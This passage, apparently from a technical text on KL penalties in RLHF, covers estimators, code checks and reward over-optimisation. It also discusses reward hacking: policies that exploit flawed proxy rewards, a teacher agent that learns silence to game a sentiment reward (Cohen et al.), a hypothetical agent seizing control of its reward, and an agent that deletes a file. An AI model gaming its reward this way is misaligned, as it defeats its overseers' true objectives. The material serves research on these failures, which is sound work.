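Sampling one token from a distribution that the program has already computed wastes information. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* uses a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. Zhang and Ba's top-$k$ KL is a compromise that takes less computation. At each position, it sums the KL terms exactly over the $k$ most likely tokens, then samples one token from the rest and weights its term to represent all of them.

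For a vocabulary of four tokens with policy probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the true KL is 0.042. With $k = 2$, the exact part is $0.6 \log 1.2 + 0.3 \log 1 = 0.109$. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so the sampled part is 0.1 times the log-ratio of whichever one the program draws. The estimate is either 0.058 or 0.018, with a mean of 0.042. A single $k_1$ sample from the same distribution ranges from −0.92 to 0.18.

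Differentiating the exact part alone leaves an extra term, the gradient of the total probability of the top $k$ tokens. Over the full vocabulary, this term would be zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Zhang and Ba subtract it with a correction whose value is zero, which makes both the estimate and its gradient unbiased for any $k$. For large $k$, they suggest dropping the sampled token, because the small bias this introduces can matter less than the noise it removes.

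Zhang and Ba combined top-k KL with an anchor that follows a moving average of the policy's weights. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These results don't separate the effect of the estimator from that of the moving anchor.

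### Checking a codebase

A setting such as `kl_coef = 0.001` does not determine which penalty a run applies. The code answers the following questions.

- **Which policies are in the log-ratio?** It should compare the policy with the reference, not with the sampling policy. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page of library documentation, the $k_3$ value is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution passed as the sampling one.
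- **Does the gradient flow through the estimate?** If not, the estimate belongs in the reward and should be $k_1$. If so, use $k_2$ on fresh samples, or $k_3$ multiplied by a differentiable importance weight. In the library verl, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` with `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` selects $k_1$ in the reward. In OpenRLHF, the equivalent is to choose the `k1` estimator and leave `use_kl_loss` unset.
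- **How old are the samples?** If the run makes several updates per batch or generates text asynchronously, look for $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ on the KL term as well as on the advantage.
- **Does the penalty enter before group normalisation?** If it does, its strength varies between prompts, and $\beta$ has no effect on groups with equal rewards.
- **Does each token pay for later divergence?** Look for a sum of log-ratios running back from the end of the response, or for a return that includes the penalties.
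- **What does the logged KL measure?** Check whether it is an average per token or a total per response. The log can also use a different estimator from the loss, and $k_2$ is a poor choice for it once the divergence is large.
- **Does the penalty pass a small test?** Give the code the policy (0.8, 0.2) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), set the reward to zero and $\beta$ to 1, and average the gradient over many fresh samples. For the first outcome's log-odds, a correct reverse-KL penalty gives 0.222.

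## Measuring reward over-optimisation with and without the penalty

A program can compute the KL penalty correctly and reach the Boltzmann-optimal policy but still produce a worse model, because that policy is optimal only for the proxy reward. Researchers measure this by tracking the proxy reward and the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference. The true reward typically rises at first and then falls. In the best-known experiment, the penalty made the policy stop earlier on this curve but did not increase the true reward at a given distance from the reference.

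### When the best-scoring response is overrated

Suppose the reward model in the four-response example scores the first three responses correctly but gives the fourth a 4 when its true reward is 0. Training uses only the scores, so the optimal policies are the same as before. The last column shows what training on the true reward would achieve with the same $\beta$.

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | True reward if trained on it |
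|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 2$ | 0.21 | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.07 | 2.71 | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.61 | 3.84 | 0.12 | 1.70 |

The true reward peaks near $\beta = 1.9$, where the policy is only 0.24 nats from the reference. At $\beta = 1$ the proxy reward has more than tripled, but the policy is already slightly worse than the reference.

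Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, express the change in true reward as a covariance under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(r_{\mathrm{true}},\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\Big)$$

A researcher can therefore estimate the effect of a reward model before any training, by scoring samples from the reference with both rewards. (The paper's sample formula exchanges the two rewards in one term, so it is safer to work from the covariance.)

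The derivative of the mean true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current $\pi^*$. The mean true reward therefore rises while this covariance is positive, meaning that responses with higher proxy reward tend to have higher true reward, and falls once it is negative. In the example, the covariance is 0.42 under the reference policy and −0.57 at $\beta = 1$. A reward model can thus agree well with people on the reference policy's responses, and optimising against it can still lower the true reward later.

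*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar correlation test and finds that a clean measurement takes about a thousand samples. In one experiment, a proxy learned to predict only an expert model's numerical scores. Retraining the proxy on new responses restored its agreement with the expert, but in every round the policy over-optimised the proxy again within 200 steps.

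### The square-root law

The earlier square-root relation between reward gain and KL is exact when rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution. Let its mean be $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying its density by $e^{r/\beta}$ adds $r/\beta$ to the exponent, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{(r - \mu - \sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

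The result is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean that is $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher. The KL between two such distributions is the squared difference of their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{reward gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a policy gains 2 points at 2 nats of KL and 4 points at 8 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

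No other policy can do better. For any policy $\pi$ at a KL of $K$ and any $t > 0$, the Donsker–Varadhan result gives

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu\big) \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] = K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the same upper bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves this bound for all sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. A better algorithm cannot exceed the bound, but the bound can be higher for a reference policy that occasionally produces exceptionally good responses.

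Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for rewards of any shape, the gain of $\pi^*$ is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 1.07 and 0.84 nats, which add up to the gain of 1.91. The square-root formula with the example's variance gives only 1.50, because the rare reward of 4 makes the upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

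### Independent errors slow progress but do not reverse it

Now let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an error that is independent of it and normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$. The exponential reweighting acts on the two parts separately. It raises the mean true reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the mean error by $\tau^2/\beta$, at a KL of $(\sigma^2+\tau^2)/(2\beta^2)$. The true gain is therefore

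$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\,\sqrt{2K}$$

If the proxy's error has the same variance as the true reward, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The true reward then rises by 71% of what optimising it directly would give at the same KL, and it keeps rising with more optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a matching result for selection by score. (This is not the Gao who led the work on REBEL.) Under the same assumptions, a response's expected true reward increases linearly with its proxy score, with slope $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$. They conclude that this kind of error cannot explain a fall in true reward.

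The argument does not require a normal distribution. If the error is independent of the true reward under the reference, it remains independent under $\pi^*$, so the covariance that governs the true reward equals the true reward's variance, which is never negative. However, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ must be finite, and heavy-tailed errors can make it infinite.

A decline in the light-tailed case therefore requires errors that depend on the response's true quality, such as the error on the overrated fourth response. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to responses outside the reward model's training range. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

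### Best-of-n sampling and its KL

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This optimises the proxy without changing any weights, which makes it a useful comparison for reinforcement learning.

Its KL has a simple formula. Let $u$ be a response's rank, the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher. If there are no ties and no single response has appreciable probability, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL is

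$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 nats for $n = 10$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. For large $n$, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the KL of best-of-$n$ sampling, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If the reference has only two responses, both equally likely, the true KL can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ becomes. The formula overstates the KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. It is accurate for long responses, which the reference hardly ever repeats, but poor for one-word answers.

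Best-of-$n$ also over-optimises. In the example with the overrated response, the true reward peaks at 1.19 for $n = 6$ and falls to 0.15 for $n = 50$. At the peak, the KL is 0.88 nats (the formula gives 0.96). The Boltzmann-optimal policy at the same KL has a true reward of 0.64, so policies equally far from the reference can differ greatly in true reward. Best-of-$n$ does better here because it uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the error in the top score does not affect it.

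### The 2022 experiments with a gold reward model

Human judgements cost too much to measure the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called this the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out a tenth of these pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs.

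One of the questions in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and had a proxy score almost four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. The gold score for this riddle recovered at much larger $n$. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

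Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, and set the gold score of the initial policy to zero. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. (The paper writes these constants as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but its $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) The first curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The second peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The fall is therefore slower under reinforcement learning.

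Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then successfully extrapolated it to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold very close to the reference policy.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score began to fall at a higher KL. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL.

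Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the earlier calculation for repeated equal updates predicts. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the two gold curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised.

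The fitted curve also suggests how much retraining the reward model might help. If a run covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gold reward of $b\,d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

### The penalty acted like early stopping

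In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward depended only on the KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL from the reference, with the same gold reward as an unpenalised run at that KL. They compare this effect to early stopping. They left the penalty out of all their other runs because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

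With exact updates, runs with and without a penalty pass through the same family of Boltzmann-optimal policies, so stopping early is equivalent to using a larger $\beta$. At a given KL, then, neither the gold reward nor the proxy reward should depend on the penalty. In the experiment, the gold reward matched this prediction but the proxy reward did not, so the runs cannot all have followed the exact path.

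One likely explanation is that real training uses up KL on policy changes that do not affect the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes exist. A penalty discourages them, so the policy gains more proxy reward per nat of KL. The theory does not explain why the extra proxy reward brought no increase in gold reward. It also does not determine the shape of the gold curve, which depends on where the reward model makes mistakes.

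Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide evidence that trained policies are far from the exact path. They estimated the highest possible reward at each KL from 10,000 reference samples per prompt, for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit at every KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it, even with the best settings from a large search. At high KL, the comparison may make best-of-$n$ look closer to the limit than it is, because reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce an estimated KL above $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats and can't account for better responses missing from the samples.

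Gao and colleagues saw signs that the early-stopping result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but may need more steps to reach that KL. The 2022 measurements do not support this claim, though one set of runs cannot rule it out for other settings.

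### Later tests of the penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, and smaller proxies. They also flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human labellers. With one reward model, PPO needed a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ to prevent over-optimisation, and that penalty considerably lowered the final gold score.

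A KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation when five reward models scored each response and their scores were combined cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Neither method notably reduced performance. Averaging the scores was less reliable, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. With noisy labels, best-of-$n$ sampling over-optimised the plain average but not the two cautious scores.

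Coste and colleagues calculated the KL values in their PPO plots with $k_2$, half the squared log-ratio, which overstates large divergences. If they applied it to whole responses, a plotted value of 150 would correspond to a true KL of at most $\sqrt{2 \times 150} \approx 17$ nats. The overstatement does not affect their comparison of final gold scores.

The ensemble result suggests that the reward model's reliability matters more than distance alone. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests this more directly. Its method keeps the policy among responses like those in the reward model's training data, but lets it move far from the reference within that region. Runs with a KL penalty over-optimised at smaller distances from the reference, whichever coefficient they used. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement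 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a KL limit reduces the policy's options, but the policy still maximises the same faulty reward among them.

### How much KL a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

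Their model has a large pool of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, and a fraction $p$ of the pool suits any given prompt. They prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The bound in $K$ is the square-root law. The other bound holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The highest of that many normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. Noise in the labels does not change this bound.

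Aouad and colleagues derive a rule that the budget $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the data bound equals the KL bound at 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this value by only 2.3 nats. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling on true reward by 24%.

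The rule gives a rate of growth, not an exact setting. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, which is 6.7 nats instead of 13.3 here. The fraction $p$ is also an idealisation that nobody can read directly from a dataset, and $p = 0.01$ would lower the 13.3 nats to 8.7.

The proof also helps explain the decline. It uses an ideal reward model that gives each response its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. The average proxy reward then equals the average true reward for any policy that relies only on those data, so optimising the proxy cannot lower the true reward. On this account, limited data alone does not cause over-optimisation, which arises when a reward model gives high scores to responses that the comparisons provide little evidence about, instead of scoring them close to the average.

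Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached on 128 new prompts, using either best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 responses or exponential reweighting of the same responses. The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explained for best-of-$n$.

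| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. For the larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

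The evidence for the budget rule is weaker. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each peak, so the fits test the peak's height, not whether $\log(pM)$ predicts the right KL. Their largest $n$ corresponds to only 8 nats. They added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results do not show the effect of collecting more labels per prompt. They trained no policies and used no human labels. However, the gold scores for individual prompts were visibly skewed, so the pattern does not seem to depend on exactly normal rewards.

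### Over-optimisation under direct methods

The same pattern appears in DPO, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with the related methods IPO, which uses a squared loss with a fixed target margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

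As $\beta$ fell and the KL grew, win rates rose and then declined. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL continued to rise. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target margin may help because the policy can't keep lowering the loss by moving the two responses further apart.

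Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, fits about equally well. The experiments therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL grows, but they don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the weakness described earlier, that fixed pairs do not constrain the probability of responses outside the data. If three responses are equally likely under the reference and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better, the DPO loss can be at its minimum even when the policy gives those two a probability of 1% each and the unjudged third 98%. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

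Response length is one visible symptom of over-optimisation. The policy's log-ratio to the reference tracked length more closely in smaller models, and adding a length correction to the loss did not remove the over-optimisation. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, so finding where it peaked required generating responses from several checkpoints and judging them.

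## When a limit on KL fails to protect the true objective

In the measured over-optimisation curves, the true reward fell once the policy moved far from the reference. But a policy can do badly on the true objective even when its KL from the reference is small. This can happen when the reward contains extreme errors, when the reference is only an estimate of how trusted people behave, or when a few tokens decide whether a long response is good.

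### How much rare behaviour a KL limit allows

Suppose the reference shows some behaviour with probability $p$ and the policy shows it with probability $q$. Sorting responses into those with the behaviour and those without cannot increase the KL, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy that copies the reference within each group attains this minimum. The table shows the largest $q$ that a limit on the total KL per response allows.

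| KL limit (nats) | Behaviour in 1 of 1,000 reference responses | Behaviour in 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

The KL divergence needed to raise a behaviour to a given frequency grows only with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability under the reference policy. A limit of 1 nat can therefore allow the policy to show one behaviour almost half as often as it could show another that is a thousand times more common under the reference.

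A very small limit on KL does protect a bounded true reward. If true rewards differ by at most $R$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mean true reward changes by at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is $0.2R$ at 0.08 nats, but it reaches $R$ at 2 nats and guarantees nothing from there upwards. Many RLHF runs go well beyond 10 nats.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1, but it mistakenly gives 1,000 points to a response that the reference policy produces with probability one in a million. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, gains about 10 points. Its KL is $0.01 \log(0.01/10^{-6}) + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.08$ nats. If the scores were normally distributed, without this error, a policy with the same KL could gain only about 0.4 points. An optimiser with this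 KL limit therefore uses nearly all of it to make the wrongly scored response more likely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL, however small, can fail to protect the true objective if the reward is heavy-tailed. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. If the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has a mean reward above $M$ and a KL from the reference below $\epsilon$.

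The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. These responses score at least $t$, so the mean score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(r>t)}$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. If $P(r>t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$, the mean score rises by about 15 points at both $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 100{,}000$, but the KL falls from about 0.15 nats to about 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, $P(r>t) = e^{-t}$, the same construction raises the mean score by about 10 points, but its KL approaches 10 nats as $t$ grows.

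A fixed KL penalty protects the true objective no better than a limit on KL does. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, $Z$, the reference's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$. The supremum of the penalised objective is $\beta \log Z$, which is then also infinite, so the objective has no maximum and the Boltzmann-optimal policy does not exist. A real model's responses are limited in length, so there are finitely many of them and $Z$ is finite, but in the example with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy still produces the overrated response almost every time.

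The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the theorem. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL near zero keeps its mean near the reference's, so training does little harm on average, though it also achieves nothing. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. To reach one, training would first have to sample the one-in-a-million response, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the course of training. They still expect a KL cap to work badly, because once the proxy reward is large, making the exploit more severe raises it more than making the other responses good.

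As described earlier, independent errors with light tails slow the rise in true reward but do not reverse it. Kwa and colleagues add that the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero if the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. (This requires tails thinner than an exponential, because with $P(r>t) = e^{-t}$ the partition function is already infinite at $\beta = 1$.) Independence is hard to weaken. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error at all. The highest scores then come from that noisy middle group. As the threshold for selecting responses rises, their true quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the selection still favours the top of the noisy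 range.)

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Sampling rarely reaches an extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible score. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL and raise the mean reward by only 0.026. If scores were normally distributed, that much KL could raise the mean by about five standard deviations.

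This is good evidence that those two models had no enormous errors at low KL of the kind the search could find. But the search did not target fluent text, and a fluent exploit would have a much lower KL because its reference probability would be much higher. A light tail also does not rule out the ordinary over-optimisation described earlier.

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. A checker that returns 0 or 1 already has a bounded reward. For a learned reward model, clipping the scores prevents the catastrophic case, but it creates a new error if the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a trading agent trained on clipped profits and losses would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

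### A reference that only imitates trusted behaviour

The KL penalty uses the reference's probabilities as a guide to acceptable behaviour. But the reference is a model trained to predict what people write, and it assigns some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that reinforcement learning can exploit this probability even if the reference learned only from trustworthy people.

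The problem starts with the direction of the KL. Imitation makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small, but together these do not limit $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{trusted})$. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.001. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is about 0.001 nats. If the policy copies the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is zero, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{trusted})$ is infinite.

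The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that performs Bayesian prediction over all computable policies and gives a policy described by a program of $L$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the utility function that the agent maximises. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, the imitator also considers a twin that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then maximises $U$. No past data can separate the two, because $E$ has not occurred. The twin's program is longer by

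$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d \quad \text{bits}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for a quantity, $v$ is the utility that the twin must reach, $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The imitator must therefore give the twins at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total weight. Once $E$ happens, the agent can follow a nearly optimal policy for $U$ at a total KL of at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats, however long it then acts. (The paper divides by $\log 2$ instead, which gives a looser bound.) If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the limit is 14 nats.

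More training data hardly helps. It can raise the bound only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This matters for safety only if nearly optimal utility is bad, for example because an agent can secure it only by taking control of its own reward. The agent must also be able to find such a strategy, and a real language model is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the environment and the reference. The agent played a teacher in a chat, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers built a hard limit on total KL into the policy instead of using a penalty, and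 set it at either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, enough to make mutual silence a good strategy. With 20 nats, the agent incurred most of its KL in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. The agent then incurred KL once more by switching from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. GPT-3.5 preferred the unmodified model's transcripts in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

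With a KL of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the model probably assigns this simple pattern too high a probability. The experiment shows that a policy can move from the reference's behaviour to simple, repetitive behaviour with only a small KL. It does not test the claim that high-reward strategies are generally simple, and the sentiment reward was crude enough to make an exploit likely.

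The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted policy, and asks a person for help with whatever probability remains. If two such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.1 and 0, an equal average gives it 0.05, but the pessimistic imitator gives it 0, so no policy with a finite KL from the imitator can take that action. With high probability, a policy that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within the same limit of the trusted policy. However, nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for a language model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

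### A few decisive tokens in a long response

KL does not weight the tokens in a response by how much they matter. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response determines whether an agent deletes a file. The reference policy deletes the file 0.1% of the time, and the trained policy does so 90% of the time. If the two policies are identical everywhere else, the KL is 5.9 nats, or 0.006 nats per token. A harmless policy that never deletes the file but writes in a slightly different style, at 0.02 nats per token, has a KL of 20 nats, more than three times as much.

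An average per token is especially misleading. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chat without changing the total KL limit, the KL per token fell, but silence was about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL. A tight total limit does restrict a decisive token, since a limit of 0.1 nats would allow deletion only 3.7% of the time, but it would also prevent almost any useful change of style. Logging the largest log-ratio at any single token is an additional check that takes little compute. In the example, the log-ratio for the deletion is 6.8 nats, which would not be visible in an average.

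For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) prove more generally that no penalty on the average divergence between the policy's and the reference's action probabilities can guarantee that a higher penalised proxy reward means a higher true reward. This holds for any divergence in a broad family that includes KL, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

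### Chi-squared regularisation

The main alternative to KL makes large probability ratios more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

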